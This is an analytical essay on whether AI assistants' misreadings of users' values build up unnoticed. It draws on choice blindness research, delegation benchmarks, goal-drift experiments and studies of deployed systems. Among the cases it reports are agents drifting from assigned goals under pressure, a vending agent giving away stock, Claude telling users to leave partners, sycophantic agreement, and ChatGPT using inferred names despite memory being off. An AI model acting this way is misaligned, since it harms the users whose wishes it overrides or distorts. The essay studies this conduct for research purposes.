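If all 28 had tossed a coin, a split at least this uneven would turn up about 34% of the time, so people may have had no idea which agent did better. But a clear majority may also have known, because the true share who would prefer the Opus bundle could be anywhere from about 40% to 78%. The split would have had to be at least 20 to 8 to pass the usual statistical test. Even if 70% of people preferred the Opus bundle, a sample of 28 would produce such a split only about half the time. If the true share is 61%, as in this sample, a reliable test would need around 170 people.

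People may also have had good reasons to prefer the Haiku bundle. Each employee made five or six trades per market, so the weaker model's prices cost them roughly $15 in total. A book they really wanted could easily make up for that. Anthropic's conclusion that people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage is plausible, but the rankings are weak evidence for it.

In one respect, the survey made a worse result easier to notice than it would normally be, because people saw the results of all four markets. Someone who uses one assistant at home doesn't see what price a better one would have got for the bicycle.

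### Bargaining skill and misread values

The price gap arose because Haiku was worse at getting a high price, not because it misread the seller's values. Both models worked from the same interviews, and anyone selling a bicycle would rather have $65 than $38. Project Deal therefore tests whether people notice a small loss, but a loss from a misread value might be easier or harder to notice.

Telling the agent to negotiate harder would probably not have helped. Buyers who asked for tough negotiating did not pay less, and sellers who asked for it did not sell more often. Those sellers did get higher prices, but almost entirely because they had given higher asking prices in the interview. Anthropic acknowledges that these results are in some tension with the car-bargaining experiment by Imas and colleagues, in which the instructions mattered a great deal.

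In one purchase that comes closer to a misread value, an agent bought its owner the exact model of snowboard he already had. It judged his taste in snowboards very well but missed that he had little use for a second one. Part of the problem was a missing fact, since a short interview does not cover everything a person owns. The mistake happened in the all-Opus market, so using the strongest model did not prevent it.

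The snowboard was also easy to notice, and its owner knew about it as soon as he came to collect his goods. If the agent had bought him slightly more sports equipment than he wanted, such as a pair of gloves in one purchase and a helmet in another, he might never have thought of it as a mistake.

### Choices swapped by sleight of hand

Psychologists have tested much larger errors by secretly giving people the option they had rejected. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), an experimenter showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

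People caught 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) on the spot, and no more than 26% when later mentions are included. Swaps were no easier to catch when the two faces looked very different, though people with unlimited time to choose did somewhat better. Some explained their choice by pointing to features that only the rejected face had. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the ones people gave for their real choices.

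The researchers called this choice blindness. *This is the person you selected* (2014) reports that when Johansson's team described the procedure to participants, the vast majority were confident they would have noticed. A user's assurance that they would spot an assistant's mistakes may therefore be weak evidence that they would.

The wrong result was in some ways easier to notice in this experiment than it would be with an AI assistant, because the participants had made the choice themselves seconds earlier and were looking straight at the result. When an assistant chooses a restaurant, the user may never have formed a preference to compare it with. But the swap was also harder to notice in that the participants had little reason to care which photograph they were holding and no reason to suspect a trick.

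### Whether preferences follow the swap

Missing a swap matters more if people then start to prefer what they were given. Johansson, Hall and colleagues repeated the card trick with 40 people and then showed them all the pairs again (*Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, 2013). When there had been no swap, people chose the same face 93% of the time. After a swap, they chose their original face again 57% of the time, and 44% if they had not noticed the swap.

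A second experiment tested whether people had simply come to prefer a face they had looked at for longer. The researchers gave 20 people the face they had rejected, without deception, and let them look at it for ten seconds. These people still chose their original face 78% of the time, compared with about 62% in a group of 20 who received swapped faces. Believing that they had chosen the face seems to have had an effect of its own. The effect was smaller than in the first experiment, however, since people in the swap group repeated only 83% of their choices even when the faces had not been swapped.

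How long the change lasts is less clear. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, ran a computer version with 32 people in Singapore. They pointed out that the Lund experiments always asked people to rate the supposedly chosen face first, and that this order could have raised its rating. Their participants rated the faces in a separate task, in random order.

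About six minutes after choosing, participants still rated the face they had originally chosen above the other one. The gap was 0.38 standard deviations after a swap, compared with 0.91 when they had explained a choice without a swap. About two weeks later, the gaps were 0.55 and 0.58 among the 25 people who came back for a second rating, so the swap's effect had disappeared.

Changes in political opinions may last longer. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) gave people false feedback about their own survey answers and reported lasting changes in attitude in two experiments, the first with 140 participants (*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*). *Lasting Political Attitude Change Induced by False Feedback About Own Survey Responses*, a conference paper, found that the change was still there about a week later and was largest among people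 who had been free to explain the false answers at length.

Yet many people who miss a swap do not change their minds. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* extended the method to investments and pensions. Among participants who did not detect a swap, 62% stuck to what they had originally wanted, while 20% made comments that implied a significant change of preference.

If people's preferences did shift to match an assistant's mistakes, even the choices they made without it would reinforce those mistakes, as in the restaurant example. The Singapore result suggests that the effect of a single mistake would wear off within a couple of weeks. But an assistant could repeat the mistake every few days, and nobody has tested what effect that has.

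### Noticing without saying so

The basic finding has held up fairly well. Taya and colleagues' participants reported 17% of swaps immediately, close to the original 13%. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* describes the effect as widely replicated and cites work on consumer preferences, moral decisions and reports of symptoms. But replications that count only what people mention aloud cannot show whether those who said nothing were unaware of the swap.

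In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this with 64 people in two computer experiments, one with color photographs and one with black-and-white faces. Each person went through eight swaps while a camera measured their pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Afterwards, the researchers told people about the swaps and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30.

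Participants later picked out 135 of the 206 swaps (about 66%) that they had not reported at the time. Their pupils had also widened on average when they saw a swapped picture, even when they said nothing about it. Many who reported only some of the swaps had at first thought they had pressed the wrong key. Of the ten people in the photograph experiment who never mentioned a swap, nine had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

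| Experiment | Participants | Material | Swaps reported at once | Reported or identified by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues, 2005 | 120 | Printed faces | 13% | At most 26% |
| Johansson and colleagues, 2013, first experiment | 40 | Printed faces | 11% | 33% |
| Taya and colleagues | 32 | Faces on a screen | 17% | 75% of people mentioned a problem |
| Grassi and colleagues, first experiment | 41 | Photographs on a screen | 56% | 92% |
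| Grassi and colleagues, second experiment | 23 | Faces on a screen | 60% | 72% |

The figures in the final column depend heavily on how the researchers asked about the swaps. Showing participants a sheet of pictures helps them remember, but it also encourages them to guess. In the second experiment, participants picked out 29% of the swaps they had not reported, but they also wrongly picked 9% of the pairs that had not been swapped. Most of the unreported noticing occurred with the photographs, where they picked out 83% of unreported swaps. The computer task may also be a poor guide to the original card trick, since people who are handed the wrong photograph can't assume they pressed the wrong key.

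Grassi and colleagues make a good case that choice blindness is partly a reluctance to speak up. For the woman whose assistant overspends, the difference between not noticing and not speaking up would appear only later. If she noticed 40 strange purchases and blamed herself for each one, she could still see the pattern when a friend asked whether the assistant was any good. She couldn't do that if she had never noticed them.

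She is more likely to notice errors when they repeat. In the photograph experiment, only ten of 41 people reported the first swap, but the odds of reporting rose by about 90% with each further one. Even so, seven of the 12 people in Singapore who reported a swap at the time missed at least one later. Every swap was also a complete reversal, and she may never suspect a smaller error, such as a slightly expensive taxi.

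People also catch more errors when they know what they want. In both of Grassi and colleagues' experiments, participants were more likely to report a swap when they had been confident in their choice. The researchers also cite a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate caught about 85% of swaps. An assistant's mistakes about someone's favorite food would probably not last long. But people tend to delegate decisions they don't want to think about, and they may not have preferences firm enough to alert them to mistakes in those decisions.

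### People who helped build their own agent

Home energy is one thing people would rather not think about. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) worked with 12 people in the UK to build agents that would answer questions about household energy as those people would. He recruited the participants through Prolific, an online survey panel, and chose them to differ in age, gender, home technology and experience with AI.

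Each participant filled in a survey about their values, personality, attitudes and home. GPT-5 turned the answers into a written description, which the participant corrected and expanded in an online interview scheduled for an hour. The participant then answered three questions about energy policy and services and compared their answers with the agent's. If the answers differed substantially, the interview comments went into the description and the agent answered again. Later, participant and agent separately answered a new survey built around five scenarios.

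Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, but their answers to the new scenarios did not support this. The agents' answers matched some people's almost completely and others' hardly at all. They matched best on questions where the participants agreed with one another, which is where knowing the individual mattered least.

The agents' errors were systematic. No agent was ever neutral on a proposal, though some people were. The agents' answers were much more alike than the people's, and the agents relied on broad principles such as choice and transparency where people talked about their families and routines. One proposal would slow the charging of electric cars when little renewable power was available. Whenever an agent and its participant took opposite sides on it, the agent was in favor and the participant was against, often because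 the participant might need the car urgently.

Such agents may share this error. If they managed charging, they would leave cars short of power more often than the owners wanted. An owner might complain about a half-charged car but could not tell from it that thousands of others had the same problem.

Corrections could also go too far. One participant opposed social tariffs (cheaper energy rates for struggling households), and the agent's description was changed to match. In the later survey, the agent opposed a proposal that involved such a tariff, but the participant was neutral. The shopping agents that treated a tight budget as an all-or-nothing condition made a similar mistake.

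Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine." By the end of the interview, most people had seen their agent give answers they liked. They could see their own details in its description, which may have made general statements sound personal, as horoscopes do. They may also have been fond of something they had helped to make. Some preferred the agent's answer to their own. One participant had wanted cheaper rates to depend on when people used power, partly to stop them from watching television all day. The agent instead stressed that poorer households can find it hard to change when they use power. The participant decided that it had "very, very cleverly captured everything that I would want."

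This could be an agent shaping someone's opinion or someone learning from a good argument, and the study cannot distinguish the two. People might also answer differently a week later without any agent, because the topic is so unfamiliar. Fell treats his numbers as illustrations because the sample is so small. The study also had no comparison group of people who took no part in building their agents, so it cannot show that taking part increased participants' trust.

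The participants never saw the agents' answers to the later survey, so they could not have noticed the errors. They had judged their agents by a few tests that mostly ended well and assumed the rest would be similar. Owners of real assistants might make the same assumption after a good first week.

### The missing experiment

None of these researchers varied the size of a misread value to find the point at which people object. A study could give people assistants that overestimate the value of their time by 5%, 20% or 50%, let the assistants make real decisions for several months, and record when each person first complains. Some participants would need assistants without this bias, because random errors cause complaints too. Others could receive a monthly total, to test whether it makes the bias easier to notice than single receipts do. Researchers could also question participants privately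 during the study to learn whether those who hadn't complained had noticed the bias.

The experiment would have to be long. In the invented case, where the bias is $0.50 and the random errors are $5, a statistician who had a perfect record of every error would need about 800 decisions to detect the bias reliably. Participants in the experiments so far saw three to eight swaps each, or made five or six trades per market. Participants in the new experiment would also have to agree beforehand to use an assistant that might be biased, which could make them more watchful than ordinary users. If they still missed the bias, that would be strong evidence that ordinary users would miss it too.

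## Tests of long sequences of delegated work

Without such an experiment, the closest evidence on whether errors build up steadily, speed up or level off comes from tests in which an AI model does a long series of jobs without a person checking the work in between. The longest of these tests runs to 100 steps, compared with about a dozen picks for the agents that chose films one at a time. This 100-step test measures mistakes in carrying out clear instructions. Other tests come closer to measuring mistakes about what someone wants.

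### Edits that should leave no trace

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), by Laban, Schnabel and Neville of Microsoft, introduces DELEGATE-52, a test covering 52 kinds of professional document, including computer code, crystallography files and music notation. Checking thousands of edited documents by hand would take a lot of work, so the researchers paired every edit with an instruction to undo it. For example, they might tell a model to double every quantity in a recipe and then to halve them. If the final recipe differs from the original, the model has made an error.

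An edit and its inverse make one round trip, and the standard test chains ten round trips, for 20 interactions. In each interaction, the model gets a complete instruction, the document as the last interaction left it, and some irrelevant files like those that clutter a real folder. A program written for that kind of document then compares the document's content with the original.

Laban and colleagues tested 19 models. By the end, three of the strongest (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had corrupted an average of 25% of the content, and most of the others did worse.

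If every interaction did the same proportion of damage, losing a quarter of a document over 20 interactions would mean losing about 1.4% each time (0.9857^20 ≈ 0.75). Few people skimming a report would spot a change that small. The average therefore looks like a good example of tiny errors adding up to a large one.

In individual runs, though, a document would come back almost perfect several times in a row and then lose 10 to 30 points or more, out of 100, in a single round trip. Laban and colleagues called any drop of at least 10 points a critical failure. These failures explained about 80% of the total loss, and the researchers conclude that the models do not fail through a buildup of small errors. By the twentieth interaction, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55% of GPT-5.4's had included at least one critical failure.

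Smaller errors persist and seem harder to get rid of than critical failures. GPT-4.1 lost 50.5 points over 20 interactions, about 44 from critical failures and 7 from smaller errors. GPT-5.4 lost 28.5 points, about 23 from critical failures and 5 from smaller errors. Between the two models, losses from critical failures fell by almost half, while losses from smaller errors fell by only a fifth. If that continued, total losses would shrink and smaller errors would account for a growing share of them.

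This pattern would be good news for the woman whose assistant overspends by $5,000 a year. If 80% of that came from a few expensive blunders, she would notice them if she looked, and would miss only about $1,000. In DELEGATE-52 nobody reads the document between interactions, so even a loss of 30 points goes unnoticed. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest ones mostly kept it but introduced errors, and a wrong quantity in a recipe is probably harder to spot than a missing ingredient.

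### A curve that flattens

The researchers also ran four models for 100 interactions, repeating the same edits in rotation. The table compares GPT-5.4's scores with those it would have received if it had kept losing content at the average rate of its first 20 interactions.

| Interactions | Content preserved by GPT-5.4 | Content preserved at a constant rate of loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79.7% | 85.4% |
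| 20 | 72.9% | 72.9% |
| 40 | 66.8% | 53.1% |
| 60 | 62.9% | 38.7% |
| 80 | 62.0% | 28.2% |
| 100 | 58.7% | 20.6% |

The damage never stopped, but it slowed considerably, which is the opposite of the worst case in imitation learning. One likely reason is that some documents are more fragile than others. The fragile ones are badly damaged early, and after that the average falls more slowly because the remaining documents are sturdier. Repeating the edits may also have helped, because a document that has survived an edit once has a good chance of surviving it again, whereas a real job would keep bringing new edits.

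*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026), by contrast, projects a decline that speeds up. In its model of teams of AI agents, a stability index made up of 12 measures falls by 0.08 per 50 interactions at first and by 0.19 per 50 between the 300th and 400th interactions. The paper is best known for a 42% fall in task success, from 87.3% to 50.6%. That figure is a projection from 847 simulated workflows with artificially generated labels for right and wrong answers, and nobody has observed it in agents at work.

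The comparison behind the 42% is also partly circular. Rath compares workflows that score low on the stability index with workflows that score high, but the index already includes new kinds of error and how often a human has to step in, and workflows that do badly on those measures would be expected to fail more often. The faster decline later in the simulation may also reflect how Rath built it. Where the two curves conflict, the measured one deserves far more weight, though it comes from single models editing documents, while Rath's curve is about groups of agents.

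DELEGATE-52 also shows that a short test can understate a problem. Removing the irrelevant files improved GPT-5.4's score by only 0.4 points after two interactions, but by 6.3 points after 20. Each extra 1,000 tokens of document (very roughly 750 words) lowered its score by about 0.7 points after two interactions and 3.6 after 20. A developer who tested only two interactions would reasonably dismiss either effect as minor.

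### What a corrupted document says about misread values

These are errors of execution, because each instruction is complete and the model does not have to infer anyone's tastes or priorities. Losing three rows of a spreadsheet is the same sort of mistake as the one made by the agent that merged two party guests with the same first name. The test shows how an undetected error persists when each job starts from the result of the last one. A skewed budget or a neglected friendship could persist in the same way, but the test does not measure how often assistants misread people.

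The score also can't show whether errors tend in the same direction, because it measures only how far the document has moved from the original. Even random errors accumulate in a document, rather than cancelling as they do in a budget, because a wrong date in one paragraph doesn't make up for a wrong price in another.

The finding that a few severe errors cause most of the damage may not carry over to values either. A model can restructure nine files correctly and botch the tenth, but an assistant that overestimates the value of someone's time will make that mistake in every decision where time matters. This is much closer to the even loss of 1.4% that did not occur in DELEGATE-52.

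After the paper attracted attention, Microsoft published *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. In the post, the company reports a loss of roughly 19% to 34% for strong models over 20 interactions, and below 1% on average for Python code. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human checking, and says that the scores do not measure whether users complete their tasks or are satisfied. It adds that commercial products can reduce the damage with verification steps, specialized tools and human oversight.

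These are fair limits on what the paper shows. Still, Microsoft sells such products, and the post gives no figures for how well their safeguards work. Laban and colleagues tested one simple setup in which models could run code and write files, and all four models did slightly worse with it. Microsoft replies that this setup does not represent a finished product. That is true, but it doesn't show how much better a finished product would do.

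OpenAI models' scores on DELEGATE-52 rose from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, released 16 months later. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 might well do much better, but no scores for them seem to be public. A different benchmark, in Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering*, includes both and tests whether a model can keep extending a program without letting the code deteriorate. By its strict standard, Astra solved about 16% of the checkpoints at its highest effort setting and Opus 5.5 about 14% at a medium one. These overall scores don't show whether quality declined gradually or in a few bad steps.

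### Wishes that the user has withdrawn

An assistant can also fail by acting on something its user no longer wants. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, call this intent drift and measure it with a benchmark named IntentFlux. They take tasks with checkable answers, such as writing a program or querying a database, and turn each into a conversation in which a simulated user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements. The user might ask for the program in one language and later switch to another, or impose a condition and then drop it. The researchers included a dropped condition only if still obeying it would change the grade.

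The first experiment used 627 tasks and one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the easy version, conversations contained on average about one replaced value and 0.6 withdrawn conditions, and the mean score was 0.476 out of 1. In the hard version, they contained 2.2 replaced values and 2.5 withdrawn conditions, and the mean score was 0.384, about a fifth lower. Because the easy version already included a few changes of mind, this difference leaves out the harm those first few caused.

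A second experiment included that harm. Eight models each attempted 125 tasks, once from a single message giving the final requirements and once through a changing conversation. They got 58% to 64% of the tasks fully right from the single message, but only 18% to 26% in the hard conversations. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, fell from 59% to 18%.

Conversation length alone does not explain the loss. When the user stated the whole task at the start and then only confirmed that nothing had changed, the mean score was 0.734, close to the 0.778 for a single message. Conversations of the same length with changes scored 0.469. But some of the loss may come from the model having to piece the task together from many messages in the conversations with changes.

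When Yanjie Zhang and colleagues looked at failed conversations in which the user had deleted a requirement, they found that the agents had often dropped it as asked but made a mistake elsewhere. In tasks that involved calling software tools, agents commonly put the new value in the wrong field. Scores on those tasks even rose in the hard version. The benchmark therefore shows that agents do worse when users change their minds, but not how much of the decline comes from agents still following withdrawn requirements.

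If an assistant keeps acting on a person's old wishes, its errors would all lean toward what the person used to want. Suppose the woman valued an hour at $30 during a hectic spring and at $20 ever since. An assistant still using the spring figure would overspend in every decision that trades money for time. The error would stay at $10 an hour, because the assistant has no reason to move further from her current value, but the extra spending would add up until someone updated the figure.

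### A partial repair

The same researchers built a remedy called StateForge. After each message, a separate tracker updates a list of what the user currently wants. When the user withdraws a requirement, the tracker deletes it, along with any conclusions the system had drawn from it. If someone cancels a conference, the tracker should also delete the plan to eat near the conference center. The main model then receives the updated list before it answers.

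In this experiment, the model scored 0.367 from raw conversations and 0.778 from a single message. StateForge raised the first score to 0.467, closing about a quarter of the gap. Two systems that only compressed the conversation scored 0.354 and 0.392, so they helped little or not at all. A summary can keep both the old wish and the new one and still leave the model to work out which applies.

The researchers then gave the model a perfect list of the final requirements but left the conversation in view. The score rose to only 0.549, so more than half of the loss remained. An assistant might therefore do worse because of what its user said earlier, even when it has an exact list of what the user wants now.

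The advantage of StateForge's own method is less certain. The researchers found no statistically reliable difference between the full system and a model that wrote ordinary recaps with the same number of calls and computing budget. In a separate test with simulated deliveries and travel bookings, the loss in partial credit disappeared when the user restated the complete request at the end. Someone correcting an assistant may therefore do better to repeat the whole request than to mention only what has changed.

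That advice works for a conversation of a few dozen messages about one task, but a person can't restate their priorities before each of 10,000 decisions. IntentFlux is also easier than ordinary life in one respect, because its users always say when they have changed their minds.

### Users who leave the assistant to find out

In *Beyond Oracle Communication*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption. Their benchmark, Drift-Bench++, simulates users who express themselves badly, change their goals without fully saying so, and lose patience. Most of the researchers work at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

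Each task starts from a precise record of what the user wants, such as a product's features and maximum price. The researchers then have a language model write a flawed request, for example one that omits a requirement or rests on a false premise. Two other models must independently identify the same flaw. Finally, the researchers carry out both the true and flawed requests to confirm that the flaw changes the result as expected.

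The user starts with a limited amount of patience. Every question the agent asks uses some of it, and proposing a solution that the user rejects uses more. When too little is left for another question, the agent has to act on what it knows. This limit makes the test more realistic than benchmarks where an agent can ask as many questions as it likes.

The user's goal can change when their patience runs low, or when the agent's question makes them reconsider. For example, a question about color might lead someone to decide they want the green jacket after all. The user doesn't fully state the new goal, so the agent has to discover it. The number of possible changes is fixed in advance, so an agent doesn't face more of them by asking more questions.

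This is unusually close to Wei Dai's worry that an assistant can change the person it is supposed to follow. But the benchmark always treats the new goal as the right one, as Christiano did when he chose to follow the user as they are now, so an agent would pass even if it talked its user into a worse jacket and then bought it.

Zheyuan Zhang and colleagues report that agents consistently do better when they interact better with the user, but still do far worse than when they know the user's true goal. This supports the view that capable agents can miss what someone wants even when they can ask. It provides little evidence about how misreadings accumulate, because each test ends after one task. The users are also simulated, and a program enforces their decision styles, such as "avoidant" and "spontaneous".

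### Holding on to a goal under pressure

The goal-drift experiments test whether an agent keeps to a goal it knows from the start. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund, with instructions either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. Over 30 trading quarters, news articles and emails from dissatisfied stakeholders pushed the agents toward the other goal but never ordered them to switch.

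The drift score is the share of its budget that the agent invested in line with its goal without the pressure, minus the share it invested that way under the pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2. When the instructions simply stated the goal, agents told to maximize profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to minimize emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Agents drifted from both goals, so a built-in preference for one goal can't fully explain the drift, though it may partly explain why they drifted further from profit.

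Telling the agents firmly that this was their only goal reduced the drift in every case. With this instruction, the best of the four models, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. Agents drifted more when they had first spent longer pursuing a different goal as a temporary step. Arike and colleagues found evidence that agents increasingly continue the pattern of their earlier actions as the record gets longer.

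Newer models drifted much less under this pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on models from 2025 with firm instructions and found practically no drift over 30 steps. Only the older GPT-4o mini drifted.

The researchers then let GPT-4o mini run the fund for 30 steps, gave its record to the other models, and had them take over. Several models that had been steady on their own now drifted too. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved even further from the goal than GPT-4o mini had. Models that reason at length before answering did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. All the takeovers started from the same drifted record, so another record might give different results.

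Switching to a better model may therefore not correct an older one's mistakes. If the woman's assistant is upgraded after a year and the new model treats the past year's taxi bookings as a guide to what she likes, it could continue the overspending, even if it would never have made the mistake itself. The restaurant assistant that learned from its own bookings had the same problem, but here the pattern passes from one model to another.

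In a related test, the agents had to pursue low emissions first and switch to profit once the fund passed a threshold. GPT-4o mini again made the early decisions and missed the switch. Most of the models that took over recognized the correct goal and put new money into profitable companies, but failed to sell the shares that GPT-4o mini had already bought. After the longer version of the first phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected this within ten steps. Similarly, an assistant that accepts a correction could make better choices from then on but leave last year's subscriptions running.

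Menon and colleagues also changed an agent's instructions after it had spent 15 steps following the opposite goal. GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, although the version of Sonnet that reasons at length usually switched. The researchers had rewritten the original instructions without sending a message about the change, so the agents that didn't switch may have missed it. A user who said plainly that they had changed their mind might have had more success.

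## Observations of deployed systems

Researchers can give an agent a drifted record in an experiment and watch what it does next, but in ordinary use nobody writes down what the person would have wanted, so the error in each decision is unknown. Studies of deployed systems have to rely on indirect signs, such as failures that people reported, conversations in which people handed over a decision, and changes in how whole groups write or talk after a new system arrives.

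### Incidents that somebody reported

Two public repositories collect cases in which AI systems caused harm or controversy, with links to press reports. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched both and analyzed 695 incidents in which an agent failed the people who used or encountered it.

The Carnegie Mellon University researchers sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure. One kind, accumulated behavioral drift, covers agents that over repeated interactions move away from their intended role or from what the user currently wants. It accounts for 56 incidents, or 8% of the total. In 43 of them, a person was involved in each of the agent's actions, which the study calls low autonomy. In the other 13, the agent took the lead.

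Within sixteen hours of its release in 2016, users had steered Microsoft's chatbot Tay into racist and antisemitic replies. In a milder case in 2025, ChatGPT began to address people by first names it had inferred from earlier conversations, including people who had switched off its memory. If the cause was a wrong guess about what people find friendly, this case is fairly close to one small misreading of values repeated across many users. But the name was visible in the reply, and people complained.

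An agent built on Claude ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers repeatedly persuaded it to cut prices and give away stock. It set prices to zero and bought a live fish, and the business went broke.

Of the three cases, this one most resembles an organization that drifts. The errors leaned one way because customers ask for lower prices and hardly ever for higher ones. An assistant that dealt with salespeople all day might face similar pressure in the other direction. However, the agent had not misread its owner, who wanted a profit. It gave way under pressure, like the simulated fund managers that received emails from unhappy stakeholders.

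The collection contains 453 low-autonomy incidents and 242 high-autonomy ones, but this doesn't show that autonomous agents drift less. Most of the high-autonomy incidents are recent, so the agents had less time to drift and people had less time to report it.

They also don't show how common drift is. Before an incident reaches a repository, someone has to notice the failure, care enough to tell others and get it into the news. Nobody would notice the invented woman's fifty-cent overspend. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the record rarely includes failures that nobody noticed or that organizations caught internally.

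Suppose the repositories record half of all conspicuous cases of drift and one in 10,000 of the quiet ones. The 56 incidents could then come from 112 conspicuous cases and no quiet ones, or from 100 conspicuous cases and 60,000 quiet ones.

Somebody eventually detected even the 152 incidents that the study classes as undetected failures. The consulting firm Deloitte gave an Australian government department a report with invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment, and an academic outside the firm found the errors after publication. Anyone can look up a reference, but if an assistant writes a person's letters slightly too stiffly for a year, there is no false statement to check.

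### Decisions people hand over in conversation

Conversation logs can include failures that nobody reported. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic.

The researchers looked for conversations that could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. A user's value judgments could be distorted when they delegate moral judgments to the assistant, for example by asking whether a partner's behavior is acceptable and accepting the verdict without question. Their actions could be distorted when they largely hand over something that depends on their values, such as writing a message that ends a relationship. The researchers define values as guiding principles that hold across situations,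 so a mild preference for the bus over a taxi would not count.

Each conversation received a rating from none to severe. For actions, mild means that the user asks for direction on a minor decision, such as whether to send a message now, but stays in charge. Moderate means that the user regularly delegates significant but isolated decisions, and severe that they outsource many decisions across different parts of their life. Anthropic gives these rates:

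| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The milder cases have more to do with drift than the severe ones, which received most of the attention. Someone who had ten conversations a day and matched the average would have about 78 a year with mild potential for a distorted action, 32 with moderate potential, and fewer than one with severe potential. Few people match the average, though. Roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

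These rates measure the opportunity for error, not how often errors occurred. The researchers could not see what users valued, so a conversation counts even if the assistant drafted exactly the message the user would have wanted to send. They compare these conversations to a visit to the doctor, who has great influence over what the patient believes and does, whether or not the doctor uses it well.

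Signs that someone had acted against their own values were rarer, appearing in about one conversation in 5,600. Typically, the user had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and regretted it at once. One user said "it wasn't me". The researchers found no such signs for value judgments, but they could detect a problem only if the user recognized it and came back to the same conversation to say so. They therefore treat their figures as a lower bound. Their method would miss a person whose letters to their brother had grown slightly cooler over a year.

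The study describes a group of conversations in which Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the users to leave. If Claude did this a little too readily, it would push many couples toward separating. But the study did not set out to measure whether errors lean in the same direction. The researchers were describing conversations they had already classified as worrying, so the descriptions don't show how often such a verdict was fair or how often Claude advised patience. On questions of belief, the most common problem was that Claude agreed too strongly with what the user already thought, which would push different people in different directions.

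Sharma and colleagues argue that these effects compound. Someone who acts on a judgment that isn't their own ends up in circumstances shaped by it, and makes the next decision from there. Over the years they might lose themselves, as people sometimes do in a relationship. The researchers connect this to the argument about gradual disempowerment. Their account of compounding is plausible, but the study examined each conversation separately, so it couldn't follow anyone from one to the next. Within single conversations, distorted beliefs tended to escalate, while the potential for distorted judgments and actions mostly stayed level.

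### A rising trend and favorable ratings

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

The cause of the increase is unclear. People were discussing more personal subjects by the end of the period, but the rate also rose within those subjects. The sharpest rise came at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the increase took months, so it seems unlikely to be the effect of a single release. Users may have become more comfortable talking about their troubles. Personal conversations may also make up more of the sample because models fail less often at basic tasks and people send in fewer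 complaints about those failures. The researchers compared conversations from different months and did not track users, so their results don't show that any one person delegated more over time.

People rated these conversations above average, whether they involved beliefs, value judgments or actions. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that a user had adopted a judgment or taken an action that wasn't really theirs. But users who had adopted false beliefs, and apparently acted on them, still rated the conversation favorably.

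A company that adjusted its assistant according to ratings would therefore get most of its feedback before the consequences appeared. The ratings are a crude measure, though, because they apply to whole conversations, the people who give them may be unusual, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated an assistant that first asked them what they thought.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training on people's preferences makes disempowering answers more common. Developers often train an assistant using scores from a second model that predicts which answers people will like. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited the assistant to take over a judgment or decision, sampled 32 answers to each, and used such a model to select among them. Selecting the highest-scoring answers neither reduced the rate of disempowering answers nor raised it much. This suggests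 that preference training doesn't cause the problem and wouldn't correct it.

### How closely people watch an agent

Programming provides detailed data on supervision because agents there take many small actions in a row. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was originally set to ask for approval before each action. Notes at jc-aiwiki on one of the company's studies report that automatic approval rises from 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions to more than 40% among those with at least 750. Interruptions also rise, from 5% to about 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes the same change and reports that experienced users step in when something seems unusual.

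Growing trust may not be the only explanation. Anthropic notes, in text reposted by The Greek Courier (2026), that some users may simply be changing a default setting to one they prefer. People who stay for 750 sessions might also have trusted the agent more from the start.

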